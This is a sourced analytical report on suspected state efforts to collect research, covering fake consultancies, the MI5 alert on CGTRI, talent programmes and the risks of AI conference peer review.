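In the best-established case, Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 to acting as an agent of a foreign power. Prosecutors said he had paid Americans to write reports, supposedly for unnamed Asian clients, without telling the writers that the work was for the Chinese government. According to court records reported by Reuters, Chinese intelligence operatives advised him to ask targets whether they were dissatisfied at work, had financial troubles or had children to support. China's foreign ministry denied any knowledge of the case.

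Yeo set up a fake consulting company in 2018 and used job advertisements to collect more than 400 CVs, over 90% of them from military and government staff with security clearances. These figures come from FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Job advertisements can be an effective way to find people with the right access because applicants identify themselves.

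On 10 June 2026, a week after the Five Eyes bulletin, the FBI seized 13 internet domains. The people behind them had been creating fake consulting sites since November 2023, according to the warrant affidavit. They targeted current and former security clearance holders and other Americans with access to sensitive government information. They used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, advertised on freelance and job sites such as Upwork and Wellfound, and pressed recruits for "exclusive" or "insider" information. The affidavit alleges a conspiracy to commit bribery, identity theft and money laundering.

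The affidavit is stronger evidence than a general warning because investigators had to set out their case to a court, but it presents only one side and has not been tested at trial. The Justice Department's headline called the people behind the sites "suspected Chinese agents", while FBI officials in the same announcement blamed China's intelligence services without qualification. The alleged conspirators have denied that any foreign government was involved. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the wider allegation of Chinese espionage "entirely fabricated", according to Kyabram Free Press' *FBI seizes websites tied to alleged China intelligence*.

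The Five Eyes bulletin has the backing of five national agencies but discloses none of the intelligence behind it. The agencies say they have identified people who took part, and that this led to prosecutions, job losses and withdrawn clearances. The bulletin names no cases, so readers cannot tell how many people were involved or what they gave away. It mentions academics as people with indirect access to government information, not as holders of unpublished research.

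### What researchers have inferred

In March 2025, Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Reuters that a network of fake consulting and headhunting firms was "targeting former government employees and AI researchers". The think tank published its evidence two months later.

There is strong evidence that one operator ran the sites. Four apparent consultancies and a Chinese internet services company, Smiao Intelligence, shared a server that hosted no other domains. Four of the five sites shared a security certificate. An error message on the site of one consultancy, Dustrategy, showed that the site had tried to query a database table called "tp_smiao". Another supposed consultancy had apparently copied its website from a roofing company in New Jersey and its description of itself from RAND.

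It is less certain that the operator worked for Chinese intelligence. FDD called an intelligence operation "likely" because of the network's resemblance to earlier operations and the people its advertisements sought. Reuters couldn't determine whether the companies had a link to the Chinese government or had recruited any former federal workers. One of the companies' LinkedIn advertisements had drawn more than 200 applications. A man whom LinkedIn listed as an employee said two contacts paid him $1,000 or $2,000 every two or three months to post the listings, but the payments don't show who was funding the recruitment. The Chinese embassy said China was unaware of the companies.

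The evidence that the network sought AI researchers is weaker still. The memo's only published evidence is that Dustrategy's website once listed an AI researcher among its "case studies", alongside a geopolitical risk analyst and a "networking specialist". The case studies had disappeared by 18 March 2025. A fake headhunter would have had good reason to mention AI that year even if it had no interest in AI secrets, and Dustrategy had partly copied a real staffing company's website, so the entry may have been part of the disguise. Neither Reuters nor the think tank identified an AI researcher whom the network had approached.

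Lesser's organisation has since found more suspicious firms, but they mostly wanted people who knew about policy. In September 2025 FDD (2025) reported on Foresight and Strategy Consulting, which had sought a remote analyst with at least three years in policy research, preferably at government agencies or international organisations. FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026) describes how a firm calling itself Nimbus Hub Strategic Consulting offered $10,000 to a staff member of the congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party to discuss American policy or trade. He told his supervisors, and the committee authorised him to keep corresponding to learn about the technique. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) describes another group of sites, all registered in 2026, which researchers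 found less than a month after the FBI's seizures.

CNN's November 2026 investigation drew on interviews with 12 people approached by suspicious recruiters. Lesser told CNN he had found more than 100 other domains resembling the 13 seized ones. He had first reported them in November 2025, and many were still active months later, according to NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information*. The government has not confirmed that all of them are Chinese fronts, and a resemblance between websites is weak evidence that they are connected, since ordinary fraudsters also copy one another.

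Two other sites had closer ties to the seized ones. One, Aspirify Consulting, had shared an internet address with a seized site for more than a year, and their email settings overlapped. The shared address would be weaker evidence of a connection if unrelated customers had also used it.

CNN also interviewed Andres Loretdemola, a consultant on emerging markets. Someone on LinkedIn offered him up to $1,000 for research on Russia, but seemed more interested in his contacts at Washington think tanks. He recorded a video call with a woman who claimed to be affiliated with Boston University and gave the recording to the FBI. The university told CNN that it had no record of such a researcher and considered the claim fraudulent, LB.ua reported. The FBI said his messages fitted the pattern in its June warrant. This supports Lesser's view that the activity extended beyond the 13 domains, but Loretdemola's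 case, like Bryant's, concerned politics rather than AI research.

The Chinese embassy told CNN that it was not familiar with the network and objected to a "'Chinese spy' narrative". In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, called Chinese companies legitimate targets for espionage in fields including AI, according to *Китайски шпиони използват фалшиви обяви за работа*, a Bulgarian report on the investigation in 24 часа. Researchers at Chinese AI companies therefore also have reason to ask who is behind a generous consulting offer.

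### False invitations to AI projects

In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Proofpoint described approaches that targeted AI specialists, though not to obtain their methods. Hackers it calls TA419 had posed as well-known experts and sent emails proposing AI projects. The people they impersonated included Lynne Parker, a former senior official at the White House science office, and an employee of the AI company Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*).

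The hackers used a false offer of collaboration to steer their targets to websites that stole passwords, because they wanted access to cloud accounts. This was hacking rather than elicitation, since the targets did not have to reveal anything about AI in the conversation. But it began like a false consulting offer, by giving the targets a plausible professional reason to reply.

This campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. They worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Reuters reported that Proofpoint said the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The company linked the hackers to China because of their malware, their internet infrastructure and how well their targets matched Chinese intelligence priorities. This is a private company's assessment, and the choice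 of targets would also fit another state interested in American AI policy. China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

Hackers could use the campaign's bait to steal research, because a technical researcher's account could hold drafts, code and messages about failed experiments. The campaign is not evidence that anyone stole unpublished AI methods, and the use of an Anthropic employee's name does not mean that the hackers had entered Anthropic's systems.

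Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, received one of the emails that appeared to come from Parker. It invited him to join a new AI policy project. He told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off", so he checked with others in the field and found that the sender was an impostor.

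## What does a hidden state sponsor gain by funding research?

Engler exposed the impostor by checking with colleagues, but this may not help an academic who joins a research project. Her partner at a foreign university is who he claims to be, his laboratory exists, and both of them want to publish on the topic. An intelligence service may still be paying for the work, possibly without his knowledge.

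On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued a public "espionage alert" accusing a Chinese funder, the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), of operating this way. Some translate the institute's name as the China Academy of General Technology. According to *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026), this was the first such alert MI5 had published independently.

### What MI5 alleged

MI5 wrote that CGTRI has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and exists mainly to fund academic research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". More than 100 academics with links to Britain had contributed to CGTRI-funded projects on AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object). MI5 accepted that many had acted in good faith, because the institute's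 links to the ministry were obscure. Some may not have known that CGTRI was involved.

Some accounts of the alert changed these claims. Mondaq's *MI5 Warning*, a legal briefing, described all of the 100 or more academics as unwitting, but MI5 did not say how many were. The Guardian's account, which appears in China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), said the institute gave money to 100 or more academics. MI5 counted contributors to funded projects, some of whom may have received none of the money.

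The Guardian also reported that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence. That is a more serious charge than sponsoring research, but the newspaper did not describe the information.

The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". It also said that academic exchanges were legal and benefited both sides, according to Infobae's *Las universidades británicas piden a sus académicos revelar vínculos con China* (2026).

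MI5's alert concerns research that a sponsor commissioned, and does not show that anyone took a frontier lab's secrets. An academic who had no contact with the lab that discovered late replay could not pass on that discovery, whoever was paying for her work. But the arrangement MI5 describes would still be improper collection, because the sponsor hid its identity from people who were deciding whether to work for it.

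### How the money reaches a foreign co-author

CGTRI could sponsor research under its own name and still hide its connection to the ministry. In May 2026, four months before the alert, NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Joint Funds* (2026) listed it as a sponsor of research programmes run with the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a major public funder of basic research. The other sponsors included a battery manufacturer, a food company and a shipping group. An academic who looked up the programme would have seen an institute with an unremarkable name listed among respectable organisations.

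She might also have missed the institute's name. OAPEN's library record *National Natural Science Foundation of China-China Academy of General Technology Joint Fund* lists several names for one of these funds, including "NSFC-GenerTec Joint Fund for Basic Research". None contains the words "China General Technology Research Institute", so searching a paper's acknowledgements for that phrase would find nothing.

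The full chain would run from the ministry to the institute, then through the joint fund to a professor at a Chinese university, and from him to a co-author in Britain. Her university may know only of the professor. If the two write a paper together and no money comes to Britain, there may be no contract, and her university's research office may never hear of the project. Any contract will probably name the Chinese university as the partner. She may not see the grant mentioned until the paper is nearly finished and they write the acknowledgements.

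Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and that even with one, tracing an overseas partner's ultimate funder would be very hard. CPNI's *The Threat*, which is official British guidance, warns academics that "you may not see the hand of a state". It says China and Russia can legally compel research institutes to work with their intelligence agencies, and that other states may also use intermediaries.

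The best-documented project shows only the Chinese part of the chain. Bloomberg found a 78-page report about the project on a Chinese government website, according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*. From 2018 to 2021, CGTRI and the science foundation jointly funded work on AI tools to analyse social media posts, detect important events and map people's connections. One aim was to build a knowledge base of "China-related key persons", a term the report does not explain. The approved budget was 2.94 million yuan, or about $440,000.

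A CGTRI engineer led the project with professors from Tsinghua University and Southeast University. The Tsinghua professor, Li Juanzi, co-founded the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and three other founders contributed to the project. It is not clear what any of them knew about the institute's alleged ties, and neither Z.ai nor the four founders replied to Bloomberg. A CGTRI representative said by phone that the institute does not communicate with outsiders.

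James Mulvenon, an intelligence researcher at a US national security contractor, told Bloomberg that the Ministry of State Security had "an obvious interest" in the work. That fits MI5's account, but a police force or a foreign ministry could also have used a map of people's connections. The report shows that the institute paid for research a spy agency would want, but it doesn't show that the institute works for one.

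Evidence from British universities is more limited. *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence* (Simpson, 2026) identifies three papers that CGTRI funded, but the funding alone doesn't show what the co-authors knew about the funder. HuffPost Greece's *MI5* repeats the Sun's claim that the institute recently funded projects at Cambridge. More names may emerge because several universities have asked staff to disclose past or present links with CGTRI, including informal ones.

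### What the sponsor gains if the paper is published

A sponsor can gain from funding research even if the results end up in a public journal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ministry wants to hide messages in photographs on social media. Many methods fail there because the sites compress every picture, which scrambles the hidden message. A front institute adds the problem to a joint fund's research topics. A Chinese professor wins the grant and invites a British specialist in image compression to work with him.

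| Month | What happens in the project | What the sponsor can learn | What other people can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two researchers agree to work on compressed photographs | Two good laboratories are working on its problem | Nothing |
| 6 | Two of their three methods fail | Which methods to drop | Nothing |
| 10 | The specialist sends code for the third method, with advice on settings | How to build a working version | Nothing |
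| 20 | The paper appears | Little that is new | The third method and perhaps the code |
| 24 | The professor emails her about a related problem | Her opinion, within a day or two | Nothing |

The sponsor has working code 10 months before anyone else. It hears about the failed methods 14 months before the paper appears, and the paper may not mention them. It depends on the professor for this information, but he can pass it on without suspecting anything because grant holders routinely send their funders progress reports. In the Z.ai founders' project, CGTRI could have learned everything directly, since its own engineer was one of the leaders.

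The sponsor may gain more from choosing the research question than from seeing early results. Without the invitation, the specialist might have spent those two years on medical scans, and a ministry that only read journals would have had to wait for someone to take an interest in its problem. Joint funds can give sponsors this choice. China Daily's *China launches new fund to deepen integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2025) describes a joint fund from the same foundation, in which private companies identify the problems and the fund pays leading researchers to solve them. CGTRI's programme may have had different rules, but its engineer helped design the technical plan for the social media project.

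The sponsor also gains a contact in the specialist, whom it can ask for more while staying hidden. Her later emails would not seem like espionage to her. In a 2022 speech, MI5's head said an Estonian court had convicted a NATO maritime scientist of passing information to Chinese handlers who claimed to work for a think tank.

Publication also has a drawback for the sponsor, because other security services can then build a detector for the third method. A ministry that needed lasting secrecy would have to alter the method or keep its most sensitive questions away from universities. If another group was about to solve the same problem, the sponsor has gained only a few months.

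The same would be true of research on training AI models. A university co-author could supply early code and a list of failures, but would rarely have results from experiments on the very large models that only companies can afford to train. For example, the gain from late replay would not appear in a university's smaller experiments.

The CIA used a similar arrangement in the 1950s and 1960s, when it paid for psychological research through a front called the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, including work at McGill University in Canada, an American ally. The agency's director told the US Senate in 1977 that the wider programme had involved 44 colleges and universities, some of them without knowing it. Today the CIA also backs AI start-ups through In-Q-Tel, an investment firm it set up in 1999. In-Q-Tel invests under its own name, so a founder who takes the money can find out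 where it comes from.

### What the law now expects of a British researcher

MI5 warned that anyone who kept doing research with CGTRI's money could be prosecuted under the National Security Act 2023, and pointed to two offences. One, under section 3, is doing anything likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service in its "UK-related activities", if the person knows, or "ought reasonably to know", that it is likely to help. These activities include anything the service does in Britain, and anything it does abroad that harms British safety or interests. The maximum sentence for this offence is 14 years in prison.

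Section 17 covers accepting or keeping a material benefit, such as money, from a foreign intelligence service. It applies to someone who knows, or ought reasonably to know, where the benefit comes from. Reasonable payment for lawful goods or services is exempt. A co-author who never received any money could still break section 3, and an academic who accepted a cash prize from the service could break section 17 without helping the service.

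A court would judge what a person "ought reasonably to know" in light of other things they did know, according to a fuller version of MI5's summary in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. This is narrower than a duty to investigate, so a researcher with no reason for suspicion would not be guilty merely because a more thorough check would have uncovered the funder.

If the image specialist had seen CGTRI's name on the grant in August 2026, it would probably have meant nothing to her. By October, if she had read the alert, she would have known that MI5 linked her funder to Chinese intelligence, and she would have found it very hard to claim that she could not have guessed whom her work might help.

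Kingsley Napley's *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says universities and researchers can no longer claim to be unaware of the institute's connection to an intelligence service. This is sensible advice, but it goes slightly beyond the wording of the offence, which depends on what the particular person knew. A court might not assume that every academic had read MI5's alert, but few academics will be able to rely on this, because the security minister wrote to every vice-chancellor and universities have emailed their staff.

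Publication makes much less difference to someone who never learns that CGTRI is involved. If the specialist asks her partner who is paying and he names only the science foundation, she may have no reason to connect the project with the alert. If he refuses to answer, she knows that he refused, though it is hard to say whether that would be enough for a conviction. MI5 advises anyone who continues such research to take independent legal advice.

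The alert does not criminalise past work done in good faith, and MI5 did not accuse the academics it had counted of offences. These provisions do not cover work that ended before they came into force in December 2023. According to 24 часа, MI5 consulted the Crown Prosecution Service on the legal part of the alert. This suggests that prosecutors found MI5's reading of the Act reasonable, though judges would still have to decide what the Act means in a real case.

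### Who can check a collaboration?

Universities can consult the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, set up in 2021, about a planned project. An official adviser explains the national security risks, and the university decides what to do. MI5 recommended the team in its alert, along with official "Trusted Research" guidance.

The service is voluntary and can only help with projects that someone brings to it. Anyone is unlikely to bring it an informal co-authorship that the research office has never heard of. The advisers can tell a university that a named funder is risky, but they cannot inspect a foreign institute's accounts to find out who pays it. Their advice also does not protect anyone from prosecution.

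Wonkhe infers from the unusual publicity given to MI5's alert that the security services' normal practice of speaking privately to university leaders had not been effective enough. Sam Olsen, an analyst at the security consultancy Sibylline, thought the alert was also meant to put pressure on British ministers and officials. MI5 may have had both audiences in mind.

Universities' need for income is part of the problem. Infobae notes that in 2023 a parliamentary committee accused some universities of ignoring concerns because they welcomed Chinese funding. *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that MPs and research managers called for tougher security measures and more resources after the alert. With more staff, research offices could trace more funders. But universities' need for income cannot explain collaborations that brought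 them no money, which individual academics may have entered simply because they wanted a good co-author.

The Record reported that the government had earlier considered making the flow of money into universities more transparent. A 2023 British law on free speech provides for monitoring universities' overseas funding, but that provision was not in force when MI5 published its alert. It would have been of limited use here, because money that a Chinese institute pays to a Chinese university never enters a British university's accounts.

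Before the work starts, the specialist could check for hidden sponsors herself by asking her partner for every grant that the paper will acknowledge, with the funders' names in Chinese, and looking for joint sponsors. This takes little time and would expose a funder whom the partner has no reason to hide, but it would fail if the partner lies or the funder is a front that nobody has yet identified.

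### When a state pays the researcher directly

Talent programmes pay researchers to bring their expertise to another country. Canada, Germany and the European Union run such programmes, and most participants move there. Some Chinese programmes have also let researchers keep their foreign post while working part-time in China, and conflicts tend to arise when researchers hold both roles.

A professor might spend two months each summer at a Chinese university. This is an ordinary visiting appointment if her employer has approved it and the contract specifies who owns the results. But if the contract requires her to file patents in the Chinese university's name on the subject she studies at home, two institutions could claim the same invention. A clause that requires her to recruit students or set up a parallel laboratory gives her a reason to share unpublished work, and a confidentiality clause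 may stop her from telling her employer any of this.

In 2019, a US Senate subcommittee examined Chinese talent contracts and found that some had confidentiality clauses and some required the Chinese side's permission to leave. Disclosure doesn't remove every conflict, but it lets the employer refuse the appointment or have the worst terms removed, instead of leaving that judgement to the person being paid.

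The best-known case involves Charles Lieber, a nanoscience professor who chaired Harvard's chemistry department. According to American prosecutors, his contract under China's Thousand Talents programme provided up to $50,000 a month, living expenses of about $158,000 and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory at Wuhan University of Technology. In return, he was to apply for patents and publish in the university's name, train its young researchers and organise conferences. He also held American government grants, and he lied to federal investigators about the programme.

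In December 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements and of tax offences, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to time served, six months of house arrest and a fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage or passing on secrets, so his case documents a concealed appointment rather than a loss of research. The case did not concern AI.

In October 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the Pentagon to add 22 foreign talent programmes to its list of risks to American research, according to UA.News' *US committee chair urges Pentagon to list 120 Chinese institutions*. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that limits on normal research contacts would hurt everyone, including American researchers. Universities can easily apply a list of programmes, but it doesn't distinguish a professor with a harmless, declared appointment from one who has hidden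 a second laboratory.

Moolenaar also asked the Pentagon to list Tsinghua University. Lieber joined its graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025 as a full-time professor, and this time the appointment was public.

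## What can a peer reviewer learn before publication?

A public appointment like Lieber's shows whom a researcher works for, but not which unpublished papers he has read. Researchers review each other's work before publication, usually anonymously and without pay. Authors therefore routinely share their findings with reviewers they can't identify, some of whom work for their competitors.

In machine learning, most leading papers appear at conferences rather than in journals. Submissions to the main programme of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The organisers must find several reviewers for each submission.

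### How long reviewers hold a paper

Authors submit their papers through OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review. They leave their names off the papers and can attach up to 100 MB of code and data. Reviewers then bid for the papers they want to read, and the organisers consider these bids when assigning them. To bid, reviewers look through the titles and abstracts of many papers they will never review. An abstract describing late replay, the invented training technique, would give away at least the core idea.

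NeurIPS (2026) set these dates for its 2026 conference, with the start of reviewing taken from NeurIPS's guidelines for reviewers:

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Days since reviewing began |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Authors submit the paper and any code | – |
| 29 May | Reviewing begins | 0 |
| 22 July | Authors see the reviews and start writing replies | 54 |
| 27 July to 3 August | Authors and reviewers discuss the paper | 59 to 66 |
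| 3 to 10 August | Reviewers continue without the authors | 66 to 73 |
| 24 September | Authors learn the decision | 118 |
| 6 December | The conference opens | 191 |

If the authors don't post the paper themselves, reviewers have it for at least 118 days before it becomes public, and for up to 191 days if it appears only when the conference opens. That is long enough to run a lot of experiments.

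Rejected papers have no set date for becoming public. NeurIPS releases them only if the authors ask within two weeks of the decision. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, reported accepting 27.4% of its 2026 submissions (ICLR, 2026). If NeurIPS accepts a similar share, most papers its reviewers read will not become public through the conference. Authors will often submit a rejected paper elsewhere, where new reviewers will read it.

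A reviewer can also question the authors. If he asks what happens in late replay when near-duplicates stay in the data, the authors have a strong reason to answer fully, because he is helping to decide whether their paper gets in. They can reply to each review with up to 10,000 characters, including new results. If he asks for code they did not submit, they can send a link through the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the paper's reviewers. He can learn much of what he would from an hour's conversation with an author while remaining anonymous.

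NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing anything about a submission. They also can't use its ideas, code or results in their own work until these are public and the author has given any permission needed. Forwarding a paper clearly breaks these rules. It is harder to say what an honest reviewer should do after learning from a submission that a technique such as late replay works, because he can keep the paper confidential but can't plan his next experiments as if he had never read it.

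One reviewer sees only a tiny part of the field. At ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. If 20 reviewers at a conference of that size passed on every paper they were given, they would cover at most 84 of the 19,525 submissions, or 0.4%. They could bid for the most useful papers to improve their chances of getting them, but a collector who wanted one particular paper would still need luck.

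### Drafts that invite correction

An author can also collect information from a reviewer by sending an expert a draft and learning from her comments. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency treats this as a form of academic solicitation, its term for improper attempts to obtain sensitive information through students, professors or researchers. Its leaflet for contractors, *Academic Solicitation*, warns of foreign scientists who ask an American specialist to review papers in the hope that she will inadvertently help their future research. According to an older version, issued when the agency was called the Defense Security Service, some senders hope the expert will correct their mistakes. The agency also noted that any feedback may confirm or refute a hypothesis.

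Suppose a foreign group has made all 20 test runs of late replay, and every one failed because, unknown to the group, near-duplicates were still in the data. The group writes a draft concluding that repeating documents is useless and emails it to the engineer whose lab made the technique work, asking for her comments.

She wants to help without giving anything away, so she makes two remarks that a good referee who had never heard of late replay might also have made. She says that the group should check for near-duplicates before drawing such a strong conclusion, and that the runs with the latest starting moment look the most interesting.

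But the group knows where she works. It cleans its data and repeats only the five runs that started latest, and one succeeds. Without her comments, the group would probably have dropped the idea.

The reviewer's comments would have been just as useful to the group if it had made up the failed experiments to provoke a correction. The draft might look the same in both cases, so she can't protect herself by judging the sender's sincerity. She could comment only on whether the evidence supports the conclusion and which published papers the group has missed. Those comments would help an honest author less, but they would probably still be worth having.

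A collector could also submit the draft to a conference. NeurIPS would have returned several expert reviews for free, 77 days after the submission deadline. But the collector cannot choose the reviewers, so this is a poor way to question an engineer at a particular lab.

Neither leaflet describes an actual case of this tactic or says how often it occurs. The tactic is plausible, but the leaflets are not evidence that anyone has used it to obtain AI research.

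### Grant proposals and the NIH cases

The best-documented breaches of review concern medical grant proposals. A proposal describes work that the applicant has not yet done, so it can give a rival a longer lead than a paper would. A rival that already has money and staff can start the experiments while the applicant is still waiting for a decision. If nobody funds the proposal, it may never become public. But a proposal is less certain to be useful, because it could only argue that a technique such as late replay ought to work, perhaps with a few early results, while a paper would report that it does.

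Roll Call reported that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, relied on about 27,000 reviewers, most of them outside the federal government. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, raised concerns that some reviewers were improperly sharing confidential information from applications with foreign entities. That December, an advisory report, NIH (2018), called breaches of the review process "uncommon". These breaches included sharing applications and altering scores to influence the result.

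NIH (2021) described a scientist who had sent confidential applications to scientists in China, despite signing a statement that he would not share review materials with anyone. This does not by itself show that a government had asked for the applications or that the recipients used them.

NIH started contacting institutions about suspected violations in July 2018. By June 2021 it had raised concerns about 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and over 90% of the cases involved activities based in China. Institutions reported some of the cases themselves.

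These numbers are easy to mistake for a count of leaked proposals. In its June 2026 figures, NIH (2026) reported removing 214 scientists from peer review, which happens to match the 2021 total but is a different count. It amounts to 78% of about 273 cases. Removal was a penalty, and scientists could incur it for violations that had nothing to do with reviewing. An earlier edition from NIH broke down 271 cases:

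| Finding or outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed affiliation | 237 | 87.5% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 198 | 73.1% |
| Undisclosed talent programme award | 140 | 51.7% |
| No violation found after review | 8 | 3.0% |
| Scientist dismissed or resigned | 121 | 44.6% |
| NIH removed the scientist from peer review | 215 | 79.3% |

The table has no category for sharing proposals, so the number of reviewers who did it is unknown and may be small. Offord reports in *NIH Raises Concerns About Foreign Influence in Biomedical Research* that most of 12 earlier cases referred to federal investigators involved researchers who had failed to disclose foreign affiliations, not reviewers who had shared proposals.

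The consequences were still serious. Besides the dismissals and resignations, universities repaid hundreds of thousands of dollars in grant money, according to Inside Higher Ed's summary of an interview with an NIH official. These penalties also covered violations of every kind. HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Has Acted To Protect Confidential Information Handled by Peer Reviewers* (2020) concluded that NIH could do more to protect this information.

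Some violations are probably easier to detect than others. A scientist with an undisclosed post abroad may list it on his papers, where anyone can find it. A reviewer who forwards a proposal from a private email account leaves no public trace, and one who describes it over the phone leaves almost no trace at all. The NIH cases show that reviewers sometimes break their promises, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

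### How much AI research is at risk?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a reviewer passing an unpublished AI paper or grant proposal to a foreign state. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Several groups often have the same good idea at once, so an author who sees a similar paper from a competitor six months later can rarely tell whether a reviewer leaked her work, used it himself or had nothing to do with it.

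Preprints probably limit the risk that a reviewer will give a collector early access to a paper. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their own names during review, and many do. Once the preprint is online, a collector no longer needs a reviewer to get the paper. He might still want the submitted code and the authors' answers to reviewers, but these would save him much less time than the paper would.

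Preprints also protect credit. For 2026, NeurIPS treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so reviewers would not reject a submission merely for resembling one of them. A group that rushed out a copy of a paper it had reviewed could not easily get the original rejected for lack of novelty, but it would still have the method.

Frontier labs may never submit their most valuable methods. DeepMind has held back some papers and delayed others, so a reviewer is unlikely to see such work while it is new. The most exposed are probably university researchers and small companies who have a good idea, need to publish it and wait for acceptance before posting a preprint. Academic AI researchers also submit grant proposals, which tend to stay private for longer than papers.

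### What leaked from OpenReview

In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. According to ICLR (2025), the conference's organisers learned of the bug on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then someone had copied details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference's papers, and the data was circulating online. The organisers also received reports that people might have exploited the bug as early as 11 November.

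The leak revealed who had written and reviewed the papers. The papers themselves were already public, because ICLR posts submissions online without the authors' names during review.

One person posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. People who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers froze the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair, and reverted the reviews to their state at the start of the discussion period. They also identified and banned the person who had widely shared the reviewers' names.

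Their account does not link the leak to a state. A collector could still have used the names to find out who works on a subject before their papers appear under their names. At a conference that keeps submissions private, a similar leak would be worse, because it would also show which reviewers had a confidential paper on their computers. ACL, the main society for language-processing research, said that anyone who used the leaked data could be banned from its conferences for several years. That may deter researchers who want to publish there, but not an intelligence service.

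A breach at another reviewing site did expose research. *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026) reports that on 16 January 2026 an attacker downloaded the papers and attachments of about 500 submissions to CCS, a computer security conference. The attacker could not see who had written or reviewed them, and could not pick out a particular submission. This was hacking rather than collection through contact, and CCS is not an AI conference. But the attacker got about 500 papers in one morning, about six times as many as the 20 leaking reviewers in the example above would see in a season.

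### What conferences can do about it

Conferences check for conflicts of interest mainly to keep reviews fair. NeurIPS keeps a paper away from reviewers who have shared an employer or written a research paper with one of its authors in the past three years, or who supervised an author's doctorate. These checks don't exclude a reviewer who works for a foreign ministry and has no ties to the authors. They may make leaks slightly more likely, because they steer papers away from the authors' friends and towards their competitors.

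The checks also depend on what reviewers declare. NeurIPS asks them to list every affiliation, including part-time consulting, but undisclosed affiliations were the most common violation in the NIH cases. NeurIPS also requires authors whose papers are accepted to name their funders and other financial ties from the past three years. Asking reviewers the same question would take little effort. It would reveal only ties that reviewers were not trying to hide, but a false answer would give the organisers clear grounds for a ban.

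Stricter identity checks would stop some impostors from becoming reviewers, but they wouldn't stop a real professor from passing papers on. OpenReview automatically activates a new profile if its owner has an institutional email address. Otherwise a moderator looks at it, which can take up to two weeks. In investigations in 2024 and 2025, OpenReview staff found 94 reviewer and area chair profiles that involved fake identities. The people behind them wanted to manipulate paper reviews, not collect research, but a collector could use the same trick to read confidential submissions. Stricter checks would also slow recruitment at conferences that already struggle to find enough reviewers.

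NeurIPS also bans sub-reviewers, so a professor can't hand a paper to students, and it forbids reviewers from pasting submissions into outside AI tools. In 2026 it ran an experiment that gave some reviewers an approved AI tool and recorded everything they typed into it, according to NeurIPS's *AI Reviewing Experiment*. These records could show that a reviewer had asked the tool odd questions about a paper. Download records would help detect someone who takes 500 papers in a morning, but they wouldn't help with an assigned reviewer, who is supposed to open the file.

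Code is the easiest part of a submission to restrict. An earlier version of the NeurIPS handbook advised reviewers to run submitted code in an isolated environment, to protect their computers from malicious code. A conference could use a similar arrangement to stop reviewers from copying the code, by letting them run it on the conference's servers without downloading it. Reviewers would find mistakes less easily, and the conference would have to pay for the servers. That would be hard to justify for code that the authors plan to release in a few months, but it makes more sense for the rare paper whose authors intend to keep their code private.

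The 2026 rules on sanctioned institutions caused far more argument than any of these measures. In March the NeurIPS handbook linked to an American government tool that covered many more organisations than the conference was legally obliged to exclude. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) named Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected. The China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or provide it with academic services. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The Transmitter reported that other researchers called the rule unfair and a threat to academic freedom.

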